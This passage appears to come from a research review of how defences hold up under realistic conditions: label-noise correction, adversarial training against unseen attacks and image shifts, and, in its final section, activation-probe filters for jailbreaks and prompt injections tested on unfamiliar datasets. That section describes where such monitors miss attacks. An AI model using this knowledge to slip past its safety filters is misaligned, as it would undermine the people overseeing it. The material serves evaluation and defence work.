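The clinical datasets show a similar pattern. On the healthcare workers' eye photographs, DISC, a method that keeps labels the network is confident about, had the highest accuracy for healthy eyes but near-zero accuracy for every grade of disease. Co-teaching matched ordinary training on the three mildest grades but failed completely on the two most severe, where a missed case matters most.

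Ma and colleagues proposed a partial repair, MedSSL. It sets each class's confidence threshold according to the class's size, so that rare classes don't have to meet the same standard as common ones. It also discourages overconfidence early in training and includes the extra loss term from SCE. At the end of training on the three datasets with real errors, MedSSL had raised DISC's average from 43.5% to 55.5%. DivideMix's average rose from 38.75% to 49.6%, which only matched ordinary training.

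With the stopping point chosen on the validation set, the repaired DISC scored 56.1%, about 2.5 points above ordinary training, an improvement the team calls marginal. The result is encouraging, but the team designed the repair after studying failures on these datasets and then tested it on the same ones.

### Wrong labels that are easy to fit

The small-loss rule can fail when rare classes make correct labels look wrong, and also when wrong labels look correct. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) studied how the second failure depends on the cause of the label errors in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*.

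The researchers began with correctly labeled CIFAR-10 photographs and damaged them in a known way, such as by adding random speckle, snow or blur. Four trained classifiers then labeled each damaged photograph, and the researchers picked one classifier's answer at random as the training label. A badly speckled bird might be labeled "frog." They trained new networks on these labels, paired with either the damaged photographs or the originals, and tested the networks on undamaged photographs.

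The comparison is an existing benchmark in which weak classifiers label undamaged photographs. Its label errors come from poor raters, while those in the new benchmark come from poor images. Both benchmarks use classifiers in place of human annotators, so the experiment isolates a possible cause of human error without using human labels. The table shows results for networks trained on the original photographs.

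| Source of errors | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak raters | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Light frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| Weak raters | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| Weak raters | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Moderate speckle | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |

At low and medium error rates, Co-teaching helped in both benchmarks, by more than 5 points with snow. When nearly half the labels were wrong, it still gained 2.5 points with weak raters but lost about 16 with speckled or low-contrast images. The overall error rate was nearly the same in these cases, so it can't explain the reversal.

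Part of the explanation is what Islam and colleagues call an *attractor class*, a class that collects wrong labels from many others. Moderate speckle raised the share of photographs labeled "frog" by 22 points, to about 32%, and only 24% of those photographs showed frogs. The weak raters had a milder attractor class, "truck", whose share of labels rose by 8 points.

A rough calculation shows why an attractor causes the small-loss rule to select wrong labels. Early in training, a network may have learned little more than how common each label is. If it gives "frog" a probability of 32% for every photograph, each "frog" label has a loss of about 1.1. The other nine labels average 7.6%, for a loss of about 2.6. The rule therefore favors "frog" labels, although three quarters of them are wrong. Training on them makes the network predict "frog" even more strongly, and the rule becomes more likely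 to reject correct labels from other classes.

Islam and colleagues also suggest that the network may learn a wrong label because it fits what is visible in the damaged image. This can't fully explain the speckle results, because Co-teaching did about as badly when it trained on the original photographs (44.9%) as on the speckled ones (44.7%). Ambiguity in the original photographs doesn't explain them either. When the team kept only photographs that all four classifiers had labeled correctly before the damage, Co-teaching still scored 46.4%, compared with 58.7% for ordinary training.

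DivideMix also did badly under speckle, but this isn't good evidence about the source of the errors. It scored 69.2%, 15 points below ordinary training, even with only 10.8% errors from weak raters, so it may have had unsuitable settings or too little data. Co-teaching doesn't have this problem, because it worked well at the lower error rates.

Collapse at an error rate of nearly 50% may also be uncommon with human annotators. The team compared their labels with those that people had given to CIFAR-10 test photographs. Mild weather and digital damage produced the most human-like disagreements, and Co-teaching helped under those conditions. Disagreements under severe speckle and blur were much less human-like, though still closer to human ones than the high-error labels from weak raters were. The experiment shows that the pattern of errors can reverse a defense's effect, but the harmful patterns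 may be rare in hand-labeled photographs.

### Text classifiers that already resist random errors

Correcting for label errors helps less when an ordinary classifier already copes well with random ones. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, a language model that learns from large amounts of general text before it is trained for a particular task. In a news-classification test, replacing 70% of the labels with random wrong ones reduced BERT's accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, provided that training stopped when accuracy on a noisy validation set peaked.

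Errors from automatic labeling were far more harmful. Simple rules had assigned the topics in two sets of news headlines, one in Hausa and one in Yorùbá, both African languages. For example, a headline that mentioned an African country or capital was labeled "Africa." Half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and these errors lowered BERT's score by about 35 points.

The correction methods barely helped, even though Zhu and colleagues gave them information that a designer would rarely have. One method received the true transition matrix, and Co-teaching received the true error rate. The best gain over BERT with early stopping was under 4 points for random errors and under 1.5 for rule-based ones, and some methods did worse than no correction. Much of this is explained by how well training loss identified wrong labels. Ranking training examples by loss separated wrong labels from correct ones with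 an AUROC above 0.9 for random errors, but the separation was much poorer for rule-based errors, and none of the methods improved it.

Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, found that a method called CETA did better on the same headlines. CETA gives one language model two different classifiers and trains on examples where they agree. It raised accuracy from 47.0% to 49.3% in Hausa and from 64.7% to 68.1% in Yorùbá, compared with an undefended baseline that also used early stopping. These gains count against any general claim that correction fails on realistic errors, but their size is uncertain because the test sets had only 582 and 379 headlines.

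The advantage didn't carry over to errors based on human annotations. Agro and Aldarmaki created training sets with 10%, 20% and 30% errors, using disagreements between people who had labeled the same examples in two English datasets. In one dataset, annotators labeled the part of speech of words in tweets, and in the other, they labeled whether one sentence follows from another. CETA and Co-teaching both scored 0.5 to 2 points below plain BERT in all six cases.

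Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, though they are all in the same direction. Some of the supposed errors may also be reasonable answers. If annotators disagree about whether "the woman is teaching the children" follows from a description of children watching a woman at the front of a classroom, there may be no mistake for a method to remove.

Cleaning the data before training did not solve the problem either. Agro and Aldarmaki removed headlines with high losses and retrained BERT on the rest. In Yorùbá, this reduced the share of wrong labels only from 33% to 31%, because the filter removed correctly labeled headlines along with mislabeled ones. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

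### Defenses that still help with human errors

The strongest evidence in favor of correction comes from the CIFAR photographs relabeled by Wei and colleagues. Three crowd workers labeled each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. About 18% of individual labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. The team also built a deliberately difficult "worst" set, which used a wrong label whenever any worker had given one, and 40% of its labels were wrong. For CIFAR-100 they collected one label per photograph, and again 40% were wrong. These errors were uneven. Each class has 500 photographs, but workers used the label "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times.

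Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, used these labels to test *robust losses*, which change how a network responds to disagreement with a label and discard nothing. Some of these losses have a simple guarantee. Let L(u, k) be the loss when the network predicts the probabilities u and the label is k, and suppose that the losses for all K possible labels always add up to a constant C. If a fraction η of labels is wrong and the errors are symmetric, the expected loss for an example of true class y is

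(1 − η) L(u, y) + η/(K − 1) · [C − L(u, y)] = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · L(u, y) + constant.

As long as the factor in front of L(u, y) is positive, the predictions that minimize the noisy loss also minimize the clean one. With ten classes, this holds for any error rate η below 90%, and the designer doesn't need to know η. Human errors aren't symmetric, so this form of the guarantee doesn't cover them, but the robust losses still helped. On the "worst" CIFAR-10 labels, ordinary training reached 61.8% accuracy and the best robust loss reached 82.0%. Several losses from other teams reached about 80%, so the improvement isn't limited to the new losses.

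However, the gains were smaller with human errors than with artificial ones. On CIFAR-10, the same loss gained 29 points over ordinary training with 40% symmetric errors, compared with 20 on the "worst" human labels. On CIFAR-100, another of Hu and Ma's losses gained 25 points with symmetric errors and 10 with human ones. A designer who expected the larger gains would overestimate the defense but still be right to use it. Early stopping might have narrowed these gaps too, since an ordinary network that scores only 58% with 40% random errors has probably memorized many of them.

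Some robust losses did worse than ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, ordinary training scored 49.7%, SCE 48.5%, and a loss called NCE 22.8%. SCE was one of the two methods that came out ahead at the end of training on the medical images. Even with no wrong labels, NCE scored 29.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.4% for ordinary training, so its low scores come from difficulty learning many classes and have little to do with human errors.

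Human label errors can be less harmful than random ones. In the CIFAR experiments, ordinary training did better with 40% human errors than with 40% symmetric errors, by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, which mixed chosen proportions of wrongly labeled web images into standard datasets, likewise found that networks generalize better under web errors than under artificial ones. Images that a web search returns by mistake are often related to the search term, so training on them may do less damage than training on randomly labeled images.

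The product titles gave the opposite result, perhaps because the networks memorized different amounts. The title classifier trained for only ten passes through the data and was largely unaffected by random errors, but the sellers' consistent mistakes still misled it. A network that trains long enough to memorize individual random errors is misled by those too.

Collecting more labels is an alternative that requires a less detailed error model than a transition matrix. In Hu and Ma's tests on CIFAR-10, replacing one worker's labels with the majority vote of three workers raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 78.8% to 85.1%. Their best robust loss reached 89.0% with the single worker's labels, so here the defense improved accuracy more than two additional labels per photograph did. Using both gave 90.1%.

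## Experiments that change the attack or the images

Once deployed, an adversarially trained classifier may receive images altered by attacks that use a different norm from the one in training or no Lp norm at all, or images that differ from the training images without any attack. The defense usually protects much less against new attacks than against the one used in training, but still more than no defense. It can do worse than no defense when the images change without an attack.

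### Changing the norm

After proving their trade-off between robustness to two attacks, Tramèr and Boneh tested real networks in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They trained three MNIST networks, each against attacks in a different norm, and a fourth against all three kinds of attack. They then tested every network against every kind. The table gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly. In the last column, an image counts only if the network classified it correctly under all three attacks.

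| Trained against | L-infinity attack | L1 attack | L2 attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training against L-infinity changes gave no protection against L1 changes, or vice versa. Networks trained against L1 and L2 changes did much better on each other's attacks. The experiment could hardly have shown a defense making accuracy under attack worse, because the undefended network's accuracy was already close to zero.

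How much robustness transfers between attacks depends on the dataset. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 changes kept 53% accuracy under an L-infinity attack, whereas the corresponding MNIST network kept none. In the other direction, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes scored 71% under an L-infinity attack but only 16% under an L1 attack.

A network trained against one norm can appear robust to others when it isn't. Tramèr and Boneh found that their L-infinity network for MNIST had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and an L-infinity attacker can't raise them past the threshold, but an L1 or L2 attacker can by concentrating the change on a few pixels. Standard attack algorithms still failed because they follow the slope of the loss, which is flat below the threshold, but attacks that don't use the slope succeeded. The network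 trained against all three norms also learned to ignore values below a threshold, which partly explains why it resisted all three attacks on only 52% of images.

Making a network more robust under one norm can make it less robust under another. Kang and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes against L-infinity changes of increasing size. They scored each network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against that same attack. When they raised the training radius from 4 to 16, the L-infinity score rose from 72 to 89, but the L2 score fell from 74 to 60. At a radius of 32, the L2 score was 42, still above the undefended network's 17. A designer who looked only at the L-infinity results would have picked a setting that was worse against L2 attacks. OpenAI, where some of the team worked, described a similar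 rise and fall in robustness to L1 attacks.

More recent models have the same weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, under several norms. Their average score across the norms was 12.3 points below their score for L-infinity alone, and their score on the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. Networks trained against L-infinity changes consistently scored lowest on L1.

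### Training on several attacks at once

A designer who can list the likely attacks can train the network on all of them. For each training image, the algorithm generates one alteration of each type and updates the network on the most damaging one, or on all of them. The training computation grows in proportion to the number of attack types, because each type needs its own search.

Training on several attacks works far better than training on one, provided the defender has listed the right attacks. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts. A network trained only against L-infinity changes resisted both attacks on 8.7% of images, and one trained only against rotations and shifts did so on none. Training against both raised the figure to 65.7%. Accuracy on each attack was somewhat lower than for a network trained on that attack alone, falling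 from 71.0% to 69.6% for L-infinity changes and from 82.5% to 75.2% for rotations and shifts.

The gap in robustness was larger for the three norms on MNIST. A network that matched all three specialists could have resisted all three attacks on at most 71.8% of images, the score of the weakest specialist, but the trained network did so on only 52.4%.

A network that resists two attacks separately may not resist a mixture of them. The same study combined a smaller rotation or shift with weaker L-infinity noise. If a mixture used 40% of the limit on one attack, for example, it could use at most 60% of the limit on the other. Against these mixtures, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% for the CIFAR-10 network trained on both attacks, and from 83.8% to 62.6% for the MNIST network trained the same way.

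Adding a second norm may also do little against attacks left out of training. Kang and colleagues averaged their relative score over six such attacks. The average was 14.0 with no defense and 50.7 after training against L2 changes alone. Training against both L-infinity and L2 changes took twice the computation and gave an average of 50.9.

Recent methods have improved joint accuracy by a few points. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a classifier that sends each image to a suitable mix of specialized subnetworks. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, the classifier resisted all three attack types (L1, L2 and L-infinity) on 39.7% of images, compared with 37.5% and 35.8% for two earlier methods. On CIFAR-100 its joint accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 15.9% and 15.2%. It therefore failed on more than 80% of CIFAR-100 images, even though its designers knew all three attacks in advance.

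Such figures are difficult to compare across papers. *S2O* (2026) reports joint accuracy for two sets of attack sizes, one with an L-infinity radius of 2 and the other with a radius of 8, and a network can look much more robust at the smaller radius. *Generalist++* (2025) calls the average of the L-infinity and L2 scores "union robustness", whereas most studies use that term for the share of images classified correctly under every attack. One of Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks scored 91.4% under L-infinity changes and 0.2% under rotations and shifts. The average is 45.8%, but an attacker who can choose between the two attacks reduces the network's accuracy to 0.2%.

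### Attacks outside every Lp ball

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which preceded the group's larger benchmark, compared 32 attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The attacks were of five types, each at six or seven sizes. Three types were Lp attacks, one changed the image in JPEG's compressed form, and one stretched it elastically.

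Training against strong elastic distortions raised accuracy on those distortions but lowered it on every other attack. This harm is visible only when attacks are tested at a range of sizes, and testing a single size can hide poor transfer. In the team's later experiments, a network trained against L2 changes seemed to resist small elastic distortions well but failed against larger ones.

The later benchmark, ImageNet-UA, tests defenses against *unforeseen* attacks. Its 2023 version, by Kang and colleagues, has 19 attacks outside the Lp family, 18 of them new. Each attack has settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes or the pattern of wood-like rings laid over the photograph. An algorithm with full access to the network adjusts these settings to cause errors. Designers may tune their defenses on eleven of the attacks, but the main score uses the other eight, which they are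 not allowed to train on.

The score, *unforeseen adversarial accuracy* or UA2, is the average accuracy of a network f over the eight attacks:

UA2(f) = (1/8) × Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f)

Here A is an attack, ε_A is its strength, and Acc is the share of images that f still classifies correctly. The standard score uses a medium strength, and the team ran a human study to check that the images kept their meaning. The table shows some of the results and each network's accuracy under the attack that was most effective against it.

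| Network | Unaltered images | L-infinity attack | UA2 | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
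| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

L-infinity training improved ResNet-50's accuracy under all eight attacks. But accuracy was 38.9% under the kind of attack used in training and 10.0% under unfamiliar kinds, and the training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than 20 points.

Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training over L-infinity training as a baseline. In this comparison, L2 training's advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the L2 network scored 39.7% and the L-infinity network 6.9%. Both averaged about 10% on the other seven attacks. The 2019 experiments support the recommendation more broadly, because L2 training did better there than L-infinity training on every attack except L-infinity itself.

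DINOv2, the best network on the benchmark, is a large model that was pretrained on unlabeled images and was not trained against attacks. Under the kaleidoscope attack, which overlays colored polygons, it scored 46%, while the adversarially trained ViT-base scored 8%. Under the JPEG attack, DINOv2 scored 14% and ViT-base scored 53%. A benchmark with more attacks like JPEG would have ranked ViT-base first.

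Other changes to training also raised UA2. For a CIFAR-10 network with L-infinity training, PixMix, which mixes training photographs with complex patterns, raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. On 100 ImageNet classes, training against image changes limited by an estimate of how noticeable they are to people raised UA2 from 22.6% to 26.2%. Adding Dai and colleagues' feature-variation penalty raised it to 29.5%.

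Kang and colleagues also report that a method that trains against several norms raised the score on CIFAR-10 from 21.4% to 51.1%. The baseline seems low, because the same paper lists scores of 41.5% and 45.8% for Lp-trained CIFAR-10 networks. The gain over the higher score would be about 5 points.

UA2 gives each of the eight attacks equal weight, which is itself an error model. An attacker who knows which attack works best will usually do much more damage (last column of the table). Neither number reflects how often any of these attacks will occur, because researchers chose the attacks for variety and ease of computation, not from records of real attacks.

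### Ordinary changes in the images

Most photographs that a classifier misclassifies have not been altered by an attacker. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including seven natural shifts that use unmodified images. One of these, ImageNetV2, is a new test set collected by repeating the original procedure. Models are less accurate on it than on the original test set, even though people find the two about equally easy.

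More accurate models tend to do better on new images too, so a higher score on a shifted test set doesn't prove that a defense works. The team therefore calculated *effective robustness*:

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the shifted images − β(accuracy of f on the original images)

The function β gives the accuracy that ordinary models typically reach on the shifted images, given their accuracy on the original ones. A positive ρ means a model loses less accuracy than expected. A defense could produce a positive ρ while lowering accuracy on both test sets, so the team also measured *relative robustness*, the defended model's accuracy on the shifted images minus that of the same model without the defense. A negative value means the defense lowered accuracy on the shifted images.

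Robustness to Lp attacks did not predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (correlation −0.05). Adversarial training seemed more relevant to video, where a model can label nearly identical neighboring frames differently. On one video test, Lp-trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points when scored on the worst frame in each short stretch. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less than expected on the worst frames, but it started so low that ordinary models still did better there. On a second video test, the average deficit was only 0.7 points.

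However, one adversarially trained model was 5.7 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Training against tiny pixel changes may have made the model rely less on fine texture, which paintings often lack.

More training data helped more consistently than any defense did, but the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, training on 300 million additional images reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Later models trained on images paired with text have been considerably more robust to natural shifts, so the 2020 figures understate what current models can do. That improvement comes from pretraining, so it doesn't show that Lp training helps.

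### Fog, contrast and noise

Artificial corruptions make it easier to find out why adversarial training helps with some image changes and hurts with others. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reported that adversarial training improved CIFAR-10 accuracy on blurred images but significantly reduced it under severe fog and contrast changes. For the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training and 55.3% with adversarial training. A camera can produce such images without any attacker.

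In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained the pattern by splitting images into low frequencies, which describe gradual variation, and high frequencies, which describe fine detail. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on gradual variation. The network therefore resists random noise and blur better, because they mostly affect fine detail, but not fog or contrast changes, which mostly affect the gradual variation it now depends on.

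To test this, the team added noise of the same total size at different frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, but the adversarially trained network did far better with high-frequency noise.

Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, and its accuracy on foggy images got worse. In the heaviest fog, accuracy was 74.3% with ordinary training and 46.3% after training on the fog-like noise. The network had become more robust to other low-frequency noise, so the training had worked as designed, but real fog differs from random noise in ways that the frequency profile doesn't capture. Training on artificial errors that match real ones on a measured statistic can therefore still leave a system less robust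 to the real errors than ordinary training would.

Training on a more varied set of alterations worked better. AutoAugment, which applies many kinds of image changes during training, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions, although it was optimized for unaltered images.

### Predicting robustness under shift

An attacker may also apply a familiar attack to unfamiliar images. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained, on six attacks absent from ordinary Lp training and on 23 changes to the images (15 corruptions and eight alternative test sets). The researchers attacked the changed images with the same kind of attack that the models had trained on.

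CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks lost an average of 18 points of accuracy under attack when the images changed and, in a separate measurement, 18 points when the attack changed. For CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 attacks, the drops were 20 and 42 points, respectively. The top model in the L-infinity ranking fell from 70.7% to 44.4% on changed images and to 35.8% under new attacks.

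Models with higher accuracy under attack on the original images still tended to do better under attack on most changed images. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two accuracies, and for most types of change it accounted for more than 90% of the variation among models. The line was much less reliable for noise, fog and contrast. One model lost 46 points under random noise, compared with an average of 9.

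Across Lp attacks of different norms and sizes, the line accounted for more than 70% of the variation. On CIFAR-10, it accounted for almost none for two of the attacks outside the Lp family, one that bends the image slightly and one that limits changes by an estimate of what people notice. A designer can therefore use an L-infinity score to choose among models when the real attack is another Lp attack, but the score is almost useless when the attack bends the image.

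A model can rank well against others and still be poorly protected. Li and colleagues extended their trend lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on the original images. They predicted that its accuracy under attack on changed images would be only 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. Under the new attacks, they predicted 52% for both datasets. On ImageNet images with fog, a 10-point gain in robustness on the original images brought a gain of only about 1 point. These predictions assume that the trends continue well beyond the models tested, which may not hold for a new training method.

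Some methods already departed from the trend. One defense ranked 70th for ordinary robustness but third when the team included the changed images and new attacks in the average. Combining training against perceptually limited changes with the penalty of Dai and colleagues gave 55% accuracy on the attacks outside the Lp family, compared with 19% for standard L-infinity training. Under the original L-infinity attack, however, the combined method was only 29% accurate, compared with 49% for standard training.

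Defenses designed for ordinary image changes were weak against deliberate attacks. CARD-Deck, a leading method for corrupted images, classified 83.5% of the changed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 64.6% for a network with standard L-infinity training. When the researchers attacked those images, CARD-Deck's accuracy fell to 0.5% and the L-infinity network's to 30.2%. A method like CARD-Deck would suit a hospital whose scanners vary but whose images nobody attacks, while L-infinity training would suit an ad blocker, which has to withstand attacks.

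### The case for Lp training

The case for Lp training doesn't depend on it covering every threat. A classifier that changes its answer after an imperceptible change is unsafe against a capable attacker. Resisting such changes is a basic requirement, and an Lp ball gives researchers a way to measure it. Mądry and colleagues themselves called for broader definitions of similarity. Taori and colleagues warn against using their results to dismiss adversarial examples, which they consider a security problem whether or not the same defenses help with natural shifts.

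There is also strong evidence that defenses partly transfer to attacks they weren't trained on. L-infinity training made ResNet-50 more robust to all eight ImageNet-UA attacks, and across hundreds of models, robustness under one Lp norm predicts robustness under others. Even limited transfer can be valuable, because an undefended network often has almost no accuracy under attack.

Larger models and datasets have raised the scores further. In Kang and colleagues' tests, CIFAR-10 networks trained on a computer-generated dataset 1,000 times the usual size scored above 51% on UA2, compared with 41.5% and 45.8% for networks without it, and were more accurate on unaltered images. But they were also trained against smaller attacks, so the data may not explain the whole gain. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes a way to harden pretrained vision models by training a few extra inputs. Accuracy under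 AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attack algorithms, rose from 0.5% to 29.5% for the small version of DINOv2 and from 1.8% to 60.1% for the large one. The extra inputs had been trained with a different attack algorithm, so this is good evidence that the defense resists a better search for damaging changes, but weaker evidence that it resists new kinds of change.

These replies justify using Lp training where imperceptible attacks are a real danger, but not treating an L-infinity score as a measure of general robustness. ConvNeXt-V2-large had zero accuracy under the L-infinity attack but a higher UA2 than the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, so the two scores can rank networks in opposite orders. Li and colleagues found that larger models were more robust to new attacks, but by much less than their gains on the familiar attack would predict.

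Researchers have moved toward testing and training against a wider range of attacks and image changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares architectures, pretraining and optimization methods using common corruptions and 12 attacks across three norms, and acknowledges that a gap to real-world shifts remains. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that cleaning an image before classifying it generalizes better to new norms than adversarial training does. Adversarial training held up better when the attack algorithm changed but the norm and perturbation limit stayed the same.

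Designers who choose a wider set of attacks still have to guess about future ones. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that researchers understand little about which other attacks a given defense will resist. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) drops the assumption that designers know every attack before training and studies how to update a model as new ones appear. These updates can protect a system only after someone has noticed the new attack and can reproduce it for training.

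## Tests of jailbreak filters on prompts from new sources

A jailbreak filter can score almost perfectly on prompts like those it was trained on but do much worse on prompts from other sources, missing more attacks, blocking more harmless prompts, or both. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an early comparison of filters, attributed missed attacks to the narrow range of jailbreaks that designers had worked with. Later studies have measured the drop in performance and looked for its causes.

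### Leaving one dataset out

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collects 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret such as a password. The harmless ones include office emails, general questions and requests for help with code.

The filters in this study are probes, each of which computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. In the usual test, called cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every test part therefore contains prompts from the same datasets as the training parts. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.996 in this test.

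The *leave-one-dataset-out* test changes only how the prompts are divided:

1. Remove one whole dataset.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Use it to score the prompts in the removed dataset.
4. Put that dataset back, remove the next one, and repeat until each has been left out once.
5. Combine all the scores and calculate the AUC.

Fomin merged two similar datasets for this test, which left 17 rounds. The probe's AUC fell to 0.912, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scored below a randomly chosen harmless prompt about once in 11 pairs, compared with once in 250 under cross-validation. The probe scored 0.997 on prompts held back from the same sources, so testing on those prompts did not reveal the problem.

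Fomin repeated the comparison on one model from Google and two from Alibaba. All four models had an AUC above 0.99 under cross-validation, and leaving datasets out lowered it by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The table shows the Llama probe's accuracy on the six datasets that have an official test set.

| Dataset | Contents | Trained on the same source | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
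| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so gaps of one or two points may mean little. The larger gaps include both missed attacks and false alarms. With Mosscap left out, the probe missed about 20% of the attacks instead of less than 1%, and with Enron left out, it flagged about 17% of the harmless emails.

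The type of attack doesn't predict well how many prompts the probe will catch. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of openly harmful requests, but the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. InjecAgent consists of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools. The probe caught 99% of these on Llama-3.1-8B and none on the smallest of the four models.

Some of the drop in AUC may come from combining the scores of 17 separately trained probes. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, and such mismatches can lower the combined AUC. But the probes also ranked prompts badly within some datasets. In the six datasets with both attacks and harmless prompts, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

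Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a type of attack, so the test partly measures how well a probe detects new types of attack. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, detection of harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, because the probe had depended on training examples from each dataset to recognize requests from the other.

The probe was still useful despite its failures on unfamiliar datasets. With both filters set to flag 3% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 60% of the prompt injections hidden in emails and other material from datasets it had not trained on, while Llama Guard, a filter released by Meta, caught 27%. Llama Guard was much better on openly harmful requests, which its designers trained it to detect, catching 97% to the probe's 64%.

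### Learning where a prompt came from

Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. In these 11, any feature that identifies a prompt's source also shows whether it is an attack. For example, every Mosscap prompt comes with the same instructions about guarding a password. A probe that recognizes those instructions can classify the whole dataset correctly without learning anything about attempts to extract passwords.

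Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, based on its activations. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing, when it used features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so that each number is easier to interpret. With the original activations, accuracy was 89.1%. A filter could therefore learn to rely on a prompt's source, though this doesn't prove that it does.

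The next step was to check which features the filter relies on only because of a particular dataset. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's *retention* is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 that falls to 0.1 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.05, and most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Google's Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, the percentage would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

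Of the 14 shortcuts on Llama, eight were active about as often on harmless prompts as on attacks, so a designer might have distrusted them anyway. The other six were harder to spot because they were much more active on attacks, which made them look like good evidence of an attack until the relevant dataset was left out.

Deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUC by only 0.1 point, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Datasets with only one kind of prompt don't fully explain it either, since the average gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both kinds.

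Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the types of attack, and training the filter so that a second classifier could not tell the datasets apart. The remedies changed average accuracy by between -1.75 and +0.7 points, although more tuning might have improved some of them.

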